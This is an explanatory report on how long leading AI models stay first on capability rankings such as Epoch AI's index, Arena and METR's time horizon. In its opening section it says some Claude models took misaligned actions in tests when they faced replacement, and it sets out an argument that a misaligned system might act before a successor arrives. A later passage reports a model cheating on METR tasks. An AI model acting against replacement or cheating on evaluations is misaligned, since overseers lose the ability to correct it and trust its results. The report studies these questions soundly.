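# How long frontier AI models stay at the capability frontier before being superseded

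## What does it mean for a model to be at the frontier, and when does its time there end?

A frontier model is the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) model known at a given date, or one close to it. The term usually refers to large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because its place depends on what other models exist. Between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 later models that took first place in its ranking. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. Developers tend to keep their models running for much longer, often for a year or more after a better one comes out.

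Both intervals matter to an argument about AI risk. Suppose a developer has built a misaligned system, one that pursues goals the developer did not intend, and the system expects a stronger successor with different goals. Its best chance of achieving its own goals may come before the successor is running, because afterward it may have lost any advantage it had or may no longer be running. There is some evidence that the prospect of replacement can affect what a model does. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some of the company's Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. This falls far short of showing that a short stay at the frontier would push a misaligned system to act early, and later sections examine the argument step by step.

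### Why a single test is not enough

Ranking models requires a measure of capability, usually a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. Researchers test many models on the same benchmark and compare their percentage scores.

A benchmark is useful for ranking models until they get good at it. Their scores then converge near the ceiling, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) and most of the field call this saturation. In an invented example, two models score 96% and 94% on a test of 200 questions. With so few questions, luck can easily produce a gap of about four percentage points between two equally good models, so a gap of two means little. The same models then score 60% and 40% on a harder test of 200 questions.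 Luck could account for about ten points of that gap, but the gap is twenty. The easier test hid the difference between the models because both scored near its ceiling.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often the top models on a benchmark are nearly tied. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical error to get R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60. Their formula implies that on those 29, the fifth-best model trailed the best by at most about 0.6 standard errors, which is practically a tie.

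The exact count should be treated with caution because it depends on the error formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which makes the errors larger and ties more frequent. When they used the full number, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category. Benchmarks with more questions resisted saturation better. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this.

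Saturation may mean that models have mastered a task, but whether or not they have, it makes the leaders harder to rank. GPQA stayed useful for a remarkably long time but was "clearly saturated" by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Saturation can also happen quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%. Its Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

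Researchers respond by writing harder benchmarks, which takes time and money and leaves a gap in the record. Older models may have no scores on the new test, and running them now would often be pointless because they would all score close to zero. As a result, no single benchmark can track the frontier from GPT-4 to the present.

### One scale for many tests

A composite index avoids this problem by combining benchmarks. If models A and B have both been tested on one benchmark, and B and C on a harder one, then B links A to C, and with enough such links every model can go on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802, so about four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. The method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers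 developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on more than 50 benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model gets one number, its capability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, on the same scale as capability, and a slope, which is how steeply scores climb as capability rises. A logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, connects them:

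expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The curve flattens towards 100% far above that point and towards 0% far below it.

This example uses two benchmarks and two models, all invented. The easy benchmark has difficulty 130 and slope 0.2, and the hard one has difficulty 150 and slope 0.1. Model A has a capability of 140, and model B has a capability of 150. For A on the easy benchmark, the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty is 0.2 × (140 − 130) = 2, so A's score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. The same formula gives the other three scores.

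| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 140) | 88% | 27% |
| Model B (capability 150) | 98% | 50% |

Running the formula backwards, from score to capability, lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose A has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, and B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. A's score implies a capability of about 140 and B's implies 150, so B is about ten points ahead.

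The same example shows how saturation makes the estimate less precise. If B had taken only the easy benchmark, a score of 97% would put it at about 147, 98% at 149.5 and 99% at 153. A difference of one percentage point, which may be luck, therefore moves the estimate by two or three points. Around 50% on the hard benchmark, the same difference moves it by only 0.4. Results from the middle of a curve therefore count for much more than results from its ends. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%.

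Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, looking for values that fit all the recorded scores at once. A benchmark gets a high difficulty estimate if capable models do badly on it, and a model gets a high capability estimate if it does well on hard benchmarks. The slopes differ a good deal. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks in the index, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

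The scores alone do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by convention, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences on this scale are meaningful. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

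Every score except those of the two anchors comes with a 90% interval, the range that holds the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds results, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in the data behind a July 2026 Epoch AI analysis, and 152 on a later page, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. These changes rarely affect the ranking much, but they can change which model is first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the July data and slightly behind it in a later Epoch AI dataset, so whether Fable 5 ever held first place depends on which version of the data is used.

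A deeper objection, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that no single number can describe what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google DeepMind's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Still, their one-number statistical model accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is good enough to follow the frontier over several years, but less reliable for ranking two models half a point apart, particularly as developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests.

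### Five events that are easy to run together

People use "superseded" and "replaced" to mean different things. In the mildest sense, a newer model has scored higher than the older one, by any margin. The figure of seven weeks is based on this sense, since Epoch AI counts every increase in the estimated score as a change at the top. The older model itself doesn't change, but its rank can fall. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 tracked models at its release in November 2025 and later ranked 65th of 248, after many newer models had come in above it.

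A newer model clearly outclasses an older one when it leads by more than the measurement error. A workable test is that their 90% intervals no longer overlap. This usually takes longer than just scoring higher, sometimes several releases, because most improvements at the frontier are small compared with the intervals.

The other three events are decisions by the developer. It can remove a model from its consumer products, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, so that ordinary users no longer see it in the menu. It can also retire the model from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests. OpenAI distinguishes three states for models in its API: an active model has no announced end, a deprecated model has a shutdown date but works until then, and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

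Last, the developer can delete the model's weights, the stored numbers needed to run it, though it can retire a model without doing so. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use after the promise was made, for at least as long as the company exists.

Two models from 2024 show how far apart the events can be. Both took first place on the ECI at release. The dates in the second and third rows are calculated from the scores and intervals that Epoch AI published in 2026.

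| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 13 May 2024 | 29 February 2024 |
| Overtaken | 20 June 2024 | 9 April 2024 |
| Clearly outclassed | 12 September 2024 | 20 June 2024 |
| Removed from consumer products | 13 February 2026 | exempted from full shutdown |
| Retired from the API | still served when it left ChatGPT | 5 January 2026 |
| Weights deleted | not known | Anthropic has promised to keep them |

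The table's GPT-4o scores are for the first of several versions with that name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook that version, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini clearly surpassed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also determines the third-row entry for Claude 3 Opus, partly because its score, as an anchor, has no interval that could overlap with Claude 3 Opus's.

The retirements in the lower rows are less clear-cut. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal, it left the API unchanged, so software built on GPT-4o kept working after the model was removed from ChatGPT. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (originally named Claude 3 Opus) gives the January 2026 retirement date. Anthropic usually shuts older models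 down entirely, but The Decoder reported that it made an exception for this one because of its popularity and made no similar commitment for later models.

A developer can reverse most of these decisions. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o, and Anthropic could put a retired Claude model back into service as long as it keeps the weights. If it deleted the weights, it would have to train the model again, and the result would not be exactly the same.

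## How long has each leading model since GPT-4 held first place?

The seven-week median comes from an analysis Epoch AI published in July 2026. GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for 352 days, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), announced the result on 8 July as GPT-4's "record run".

The analysis gives durations for only the six longest leads. The scores and release dates behind it are public, so readers can calculate the other leads and the effect of choices that aren't apparent from the headline figure.

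### How the count works

The index covered 168 models released since January 2023. A model counts as a leader if it scored higher than every earlier model, and its lead lasts until the release of the next model with a higher score. For example, GPT-4o, which has a score of 128.8, came out on 13 May 2024 and led for 38 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 20 June with a score of 130.

The list counts each model's time in first place from its release, but scores come out later. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the post that ProPakistani quoted about its first place on the index is dated 16 June. All the scores come from one later version of the index, so the list shows which model was ahead in hindsight. People following the field at the time might have named a different leader, or none.

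The count begins with GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 because the public index has no scores for models released before that year. The index therefore cannot show whether a one-year lead was unusual before then. Epoch AI thinks earlier models are unlikely to have led for that long, but it bases this on provisional, highly uncertain scores.

### Every lead from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro

The scores in this table come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The day counts are calculated from the release dates in the July analysis.

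| Model | Developer | First place from | ECI score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
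| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
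| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |

The 16 leads after GPT-4 lasted a median of 48 days and a mean of 52. Ten lasted between 34 and 61 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex each led for less than a month. The three leads of more than 80 days were consecutive, running from June 2024 to March 2025, and made up a third of the whole period. The six longest leads match those in the July analysis.

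Because of those long leads, the median understates how long the model in first place on a given day holds that position. A day picked at random between February 2024 and June 2026 is more likely to fall in a long lead than in a short one. Weighting each lead by its length gives an average of 62 days, with an average of 31 days remaining from the day picked.

### Sixteen leaders or seventeen?

The table has 16 models after GPT-4, while Epoch AI counts 17. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports this figure as 17 changes of lead since Claude 3 Opus took first place, which would require 18 models. Getting either 17 or 18 from the published scores requires an extra assumption.

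The count may include GPT-4, although the analysis calls Claude 3 Opus the first of the 17. It could include Claude Fable 5, but the analysis names GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. It could also include Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, in the July scores. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and it scored 0.3 points higher, but a program that processed releases one at a time could have recorded Opus 4.6 as a leader for zero days.

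The public data do not show which explanation is right. The choice makes little difference to the median, which stays between 47 and 49 days if any one of the three models is added to the list.

### What counts as the release date

Two of Epoch AI's files give different release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind released an experimental version on 25 March 2025 and a preview version on 31 March. Epoch AI's July analysis must have used the earlier date, because only that date gives o1 a lead of 98 days. The September file uses the later date, which would give o1 104 days and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16. The July analysis's claim that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more would then be false. The median lead is 48 days with either date. The table uses 25 March because developers could already use the experimental version through the API.

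Other dates are open to the same kind of doubt. The July file has one column for the release of a particular version and another for the model's publication, and for three of the leaders the two differ by more than a day:

- Claude 3 Opus has a version date of 29 February 2024, which is also the date in its technical name, and a publication date of 4 March.
- o1 has a version date of 17 December 2024 and a publication date of 5 December.
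- o3 has a version date of 16 April 2025 and a publication date of 20 December 2024, almost four months earlier.

Using the publication dates for these three models shortens o1's lead from 98 days to 15, because o3 follows it so quickly. o3 then leads for 172 days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never takes first place. This is only a test of how much the dates matter, since o3's score belongs to the version released in April. The individual leads depend heavily on which dates are used, but the median hardly changes, at 47 days.

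### How secure is GPT-4's year?

The length of GPT-4's lead depends on a very small difference in ECI scores. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 and updated it on 25 January 2024. The July file has no ECI score for this preview, so the preview could not have ended GPT-4's lead in that file. In the September data, the preview scores 126.0 and GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval of about 121 to 130 for GPT-4.

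If the preview had scored a quarter of a point more, GPT-4's lead would have ended after 317 days, on 25 January 2024, the date Epoch AI gives for the preview. Using the date it first appeared, in November 2023, would shorten the lead to 237 days. GPT-4's score may be a little high, since OpenAI's June 2023 update of the same model scores only 121.9. The update may have been worse, but a gap of more than four points between two versions released three months apart could also be noise.

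GPT-4's lead could also have been longer. Claude 3 Opus is ahead of it by only 0.3 points in the September data, compared with 1.0 in July. If Claude 3 Opus had scored just below GPT-4, the lead would have lasted until the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, for a total of 392 days. The 352-day figure is therefore much less exact than it looks, but even the lowest alternative, 237 days, is more than twice as long as o1's lead.

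### From June to December 2026

Whether Claude Fable 5 belongs on the list depends on the version of the index. ProPakistani reported it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in mid-June 2026, but it was 0.3 points behind in the July file and 0.8 points ahead in the September data. The most recent version is the best available basis for the list, so Fable 5 counts as a leader here.

No model released between then and 13 August, the last release date in the data, scored higher than Fable 5's 162.5. Claude Opus 5 came closest at 161.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1.

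Fable 5's lead ended around the start of September, but the exact day is uncertain because two strong models came out almost together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 between Monday 31 August and Wednesday 2 September, since Stratechery's weekly summary reported the release in the week ending Friday 4 September and Signal65 had already tested the model on 2 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

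In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The summary has no score for Fable 5, but in the earlier data it was 1.4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. If that gap held, Fable 5 would score about 163.4, just below Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 therefore probably held first place, for one to three days, though this is not certain because the scores are rounded and the margin is only about half a point.

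GPT-6 Astra led for 67 days, until Claude Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November. The 11 November edition of *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen three points since Lee's figure, another example of scores changing after release.

Whether Fable 5.2 is still first is unclear. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI. They are roughly tied. If GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead at all, Fable 5.2 led for at most eight days. If it is slightly behind, Fable 5.2 had led for 26 days by 5 December and was still first. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first, but it uses a different index, so it doesn't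 settle which model leads the ECI.

| Model | Developer | First place from | ECI score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 83 to 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (probably) | Anthropic | 31 August to 2 September 2026 | 164 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 166, later 169 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 | at most 8, or 26 and still running |

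The scores in this table come from different versions of the index, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Adding the completed leads to the earlier list gives a median lead of 49 days with Fable 5.1 included and 52 days without it.

The uncertainty about Fable 5 matters more for the longest leads. If GPT-5.5 Pro was better than Fable 5, as it was in the July file, it would have stayed first from 23 April until the start of September. That is 130 to 133 days, the longest lead since GPT-4. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat it in the September data, though Opus 5 came within about 0.1 points. Whether those four months contain one long lead or two shorter ones depends on a difference of less than one point.

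### A leader that nobody could use

Fable 5 was unavailable for part of its time in first place. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare article from October 2026. The method for calculating the ECI leads uses only release dates, so a model that is off the market keeps its place until a better one comes out.

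Subtracting the 19 days when Fable 5 was withdrawn leaves it with 64 to 67 days as the most capable available model. GPT-5.5 Pro was again the highest-scoring available model during the withdrawal, which raises its total from 47 days to 66, split into two periods. Counting only the days when each model was available, the two led for almost the same time, although Fable 5 led for nearly twice as long on the standard count.

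The standard count is the right one for determining which existing model is most capable, since withdrawing Fable 5 did not make it any less capable. Availability matters more when considering what a model can do in the world, because a withdrawn model has no outside users, though its developer may still use it internally.

A smaller complication is that a product sometimes passes questions to another model, so its rank can depend partly on that model's answers. In a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 fell back on 9% of the questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had already lost its place near the top.

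### Leads by developer

A model can lose first place to a rival's model or to a newer one from its own developer. Counting a developer's consecutive leads as one therefore gives fewer changes in first place.

| Developer | Held first place | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
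| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | March to April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November to December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
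| Anthropic | June to September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, probably Fable 5.1 | 86 |
| OpenAI | September to November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 67 |

After GPT-4's lead ended, developers held first place for a median of 78 days at a time, well above the median for a single model. OpenAI's three longest stretches in this period lasted about six or seven months each. Of the 984 days from the end of GPT-4's lead to the release of Fable 5.2, OpenAI was first for 74%, Anthropic for 21% and Google DeepMind for 5%.

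No other developer has led on the ECI since GPT-4, although two came close. In the September data, xAI's Grok 4 was 0.6 points short of first place in July 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was one point short in July 2024. The Chinese model closest to first place on release was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which was 2.7 points short in July 2025.

In 8 of the 17 successions from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5, the old and new leaders came from the same developer, which was OpenAI every time. Counting up to Fable 5.2 gives 8 of 19, or 9 of 20 if Fable 5.1 did take first place, which would be the only such case outside OpenAI. The common finding that about half of all leaders lose first place to a model from the same developer therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's release schedule.

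Two of the eight successions are arguably not changes of model. According to the July file, o3-pro is an enhanced version of o3, and GPT-5 Pro is similarly related to GPT-5. Treating each pair as one model gives o3 a lead of 113 days and GPT-5 a lead of 103, both longer than o1's. Leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions has the same effect in the data from September, because the standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out on the same days and would have taken first place instead. The number of leads falls from 16 to 14, and the median is still 48 days.

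A model's lead can also be measured by how long it took a rival to release something better, ignoring the developer's own newer models. GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days, but no rival passed it until Gemini 3 Pro came out, 103 days after GPT-5's release. No rival passed o3 for 216 days, although Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84. Across all 16 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median is 90 days with the September scores and 78 with the July scores.

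A leading model has typically had about seven weeks before any developer released a better one, and 11 to 13 weeks before a rival did. The difference comes entirely from OpenAI replacing its own leading models. This difference matters for the argument about misaligned systems if a system would regard a successor from its own developer differently from a rival's model. It might do so because it is more likely to share goals with the successor, for instance, or because its own developer decides when to shut it down.

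## Do other rankings show leads of the same length?

The seven-week median comes from a single index. Other rankings also show leads of roughly one to two months, although their records have more gaps. They differ much more on which model leads than on how long it leads.

### Arena's ranking by public vote

Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. By September 2025 Arena had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

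Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each model gets one rating, and only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. As with the ECI, the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when the site was called LMArena, sets it by holding one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points.

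Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the ranking from 22 June 2025, shows that the differences can be small. A Google model led with 1480 points, followed by another Google model with 1446. By the formula, that 34-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 55% of the time. At least five models from four companies shared third place, with ratings between 1419 and 1427.

Arena has also studied how long its leaders last, starting with GPT-4 in mid-2023. Smith reported on the website Aigazine that the average leader held first place for about 35 days. Most dropped out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten after about seven. By then o1 had fallen to 56th place and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

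Arena's leads are a third to a half shorter than ECI's. They average 35 days, compared with an ECI mean of 52 days for the leads after GPT-4's and 70 days with GPT-4's included. The comparison uses ECI's mean rather than its median because the Arena figure is an average.

Arena's three figures also suggest that many of the models that passed former leaders never reached first place themselves. If a new leader arrived every 35 days and no other models entered near the top, a model would leave the top five after 175 days, or nearly six months, and the top ten after 350 days, or about eleven and a half months. Most former leaders left the top ten in about seven months.

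One likely reason for the shorter leads is that Arena is a live ranking, so new votes can swap two close models back and forth. The ECI list uses a single later version of the scores, so a model that has lost first place cannot regain it. Arena also needs votes before it can list a model, so a model may appear there days after its release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as joining the main text ranking on 2 September 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 11 September, eight days after its release. Fable 5.1 was therefore on the ranking for nine days without its closest rival, although the two models were released one to three days apart.

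### Private testing and voters' taste

Developers can test unreleased versions of a model on Arena before choosing one to launch. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a margin of error of six points either way, as the leader's did in June 2025. The highest of the ten ratings will be about five points too high on average, just by chance. An error of that size would not erase a 34-point lead, but it could easily change the order of the models that shared third place.

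Willison summarised a critique of Arena in which the critics objected to private testing, among other things. They also found that Arena entered models from a few companies, notably Google and OpenAI, in far more contests than those from other companies, and that it had silently removed 205 of 243 public models. Arena replied that it had designed its policy to stop developers from simply reporting their best test score. The policy keeps a lucky test score from raising the published rating, provided that rating is based on votes cast after the launch. Developers can still gain an advantage by testing many versions and launching the one voters actually prefer.

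Voters may not prefer the most capable model. A long or neatly formatted answer can win votes without being more accurate, so Arena also calculates a ranking that adjusts for style. In June 2025, an xAI model fell from joint third on the ordinary ranking to eighth on the adjusted one, and a DeepSeek model fell from third to sixth. The same model led both rankings. Willison quotes a speaker from Meta who called many such benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a great model but was not near the top.

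Arena continues to correct for biases as it finds them. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation. These corrections make the ratings fairer, but its 35-day figure still measures how long a model remains the public's favourite, which is only loosely related to how long it remains the most capable.

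### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's original method. Skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR measures each task's length by how long the people take. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, much like the ECI's but with task length in place of benchmark difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

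A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated log of measurements from which most of the records up to May 2026 can be reconstructed. In the table, the horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from *How to game the METR plot*, those for the next three models come from tdko, a forum user, and the rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The day counts are calculated twice, once using the dates when METR published its results and once using the models' release dates.

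| Model | 50% time horizon | METR published | Days as record holder, by publication | Days as record holder, by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 March 2025 | 28 | 51 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 16 April 2025 | 95 | 84 |
| Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 20 July 2025 | 17 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 6 August 2025 | 135 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 19 December 2025 | 47 | 17 |
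| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 4 February 2026 | 16 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 20 February 2026 | 77 | unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8 May 2026 | unclear | unclear |

The median lead is 47 days by publication date and 54 by release date. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added on 19 November 2025, may have held the record between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Including it lowers the medians to 39 and 51 days. The count for Opus 4.6 assumes that neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro, both measured in April, beat it.

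The medians are close to the ECI's, but the individual leads are unreliable. METR took almost eight weeks to publish a result for GPT-5.2, so Opus 4.5 appears to have led for 47 days by publication date but 17 by release date. GPT-5.2 appears to have led for 16 days by publication date and 56 by release date.

The measurement error is also large. METR (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes GPT-5.2's estimate. The error is large mainly because the test has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the earlier test, which had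 only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell.

By June 2026, the scoring rules could determine whether a new model took the lead. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to a July 2026 eWeek article. The first result put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the second was a record by a huge margin.

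METR has no result for some leading models, which makes the previous leader's lead look longer. In May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as unmeasured, although the Pro version of GPT-5.5 was then first on the ECI. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and its staff can't test every model.

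METR has since begun to rely less on a single number. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and based this mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic. The title of its 20 November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

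### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages scores on about ten benchmarks, using weights the company chooses. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the data.

The early part of the index's 2026 record comes from news reports. GPT-5.2 led when version 4.0 came out in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro then took first place, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the lead with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* lists Claude Opus 4.8 first on 31 May.

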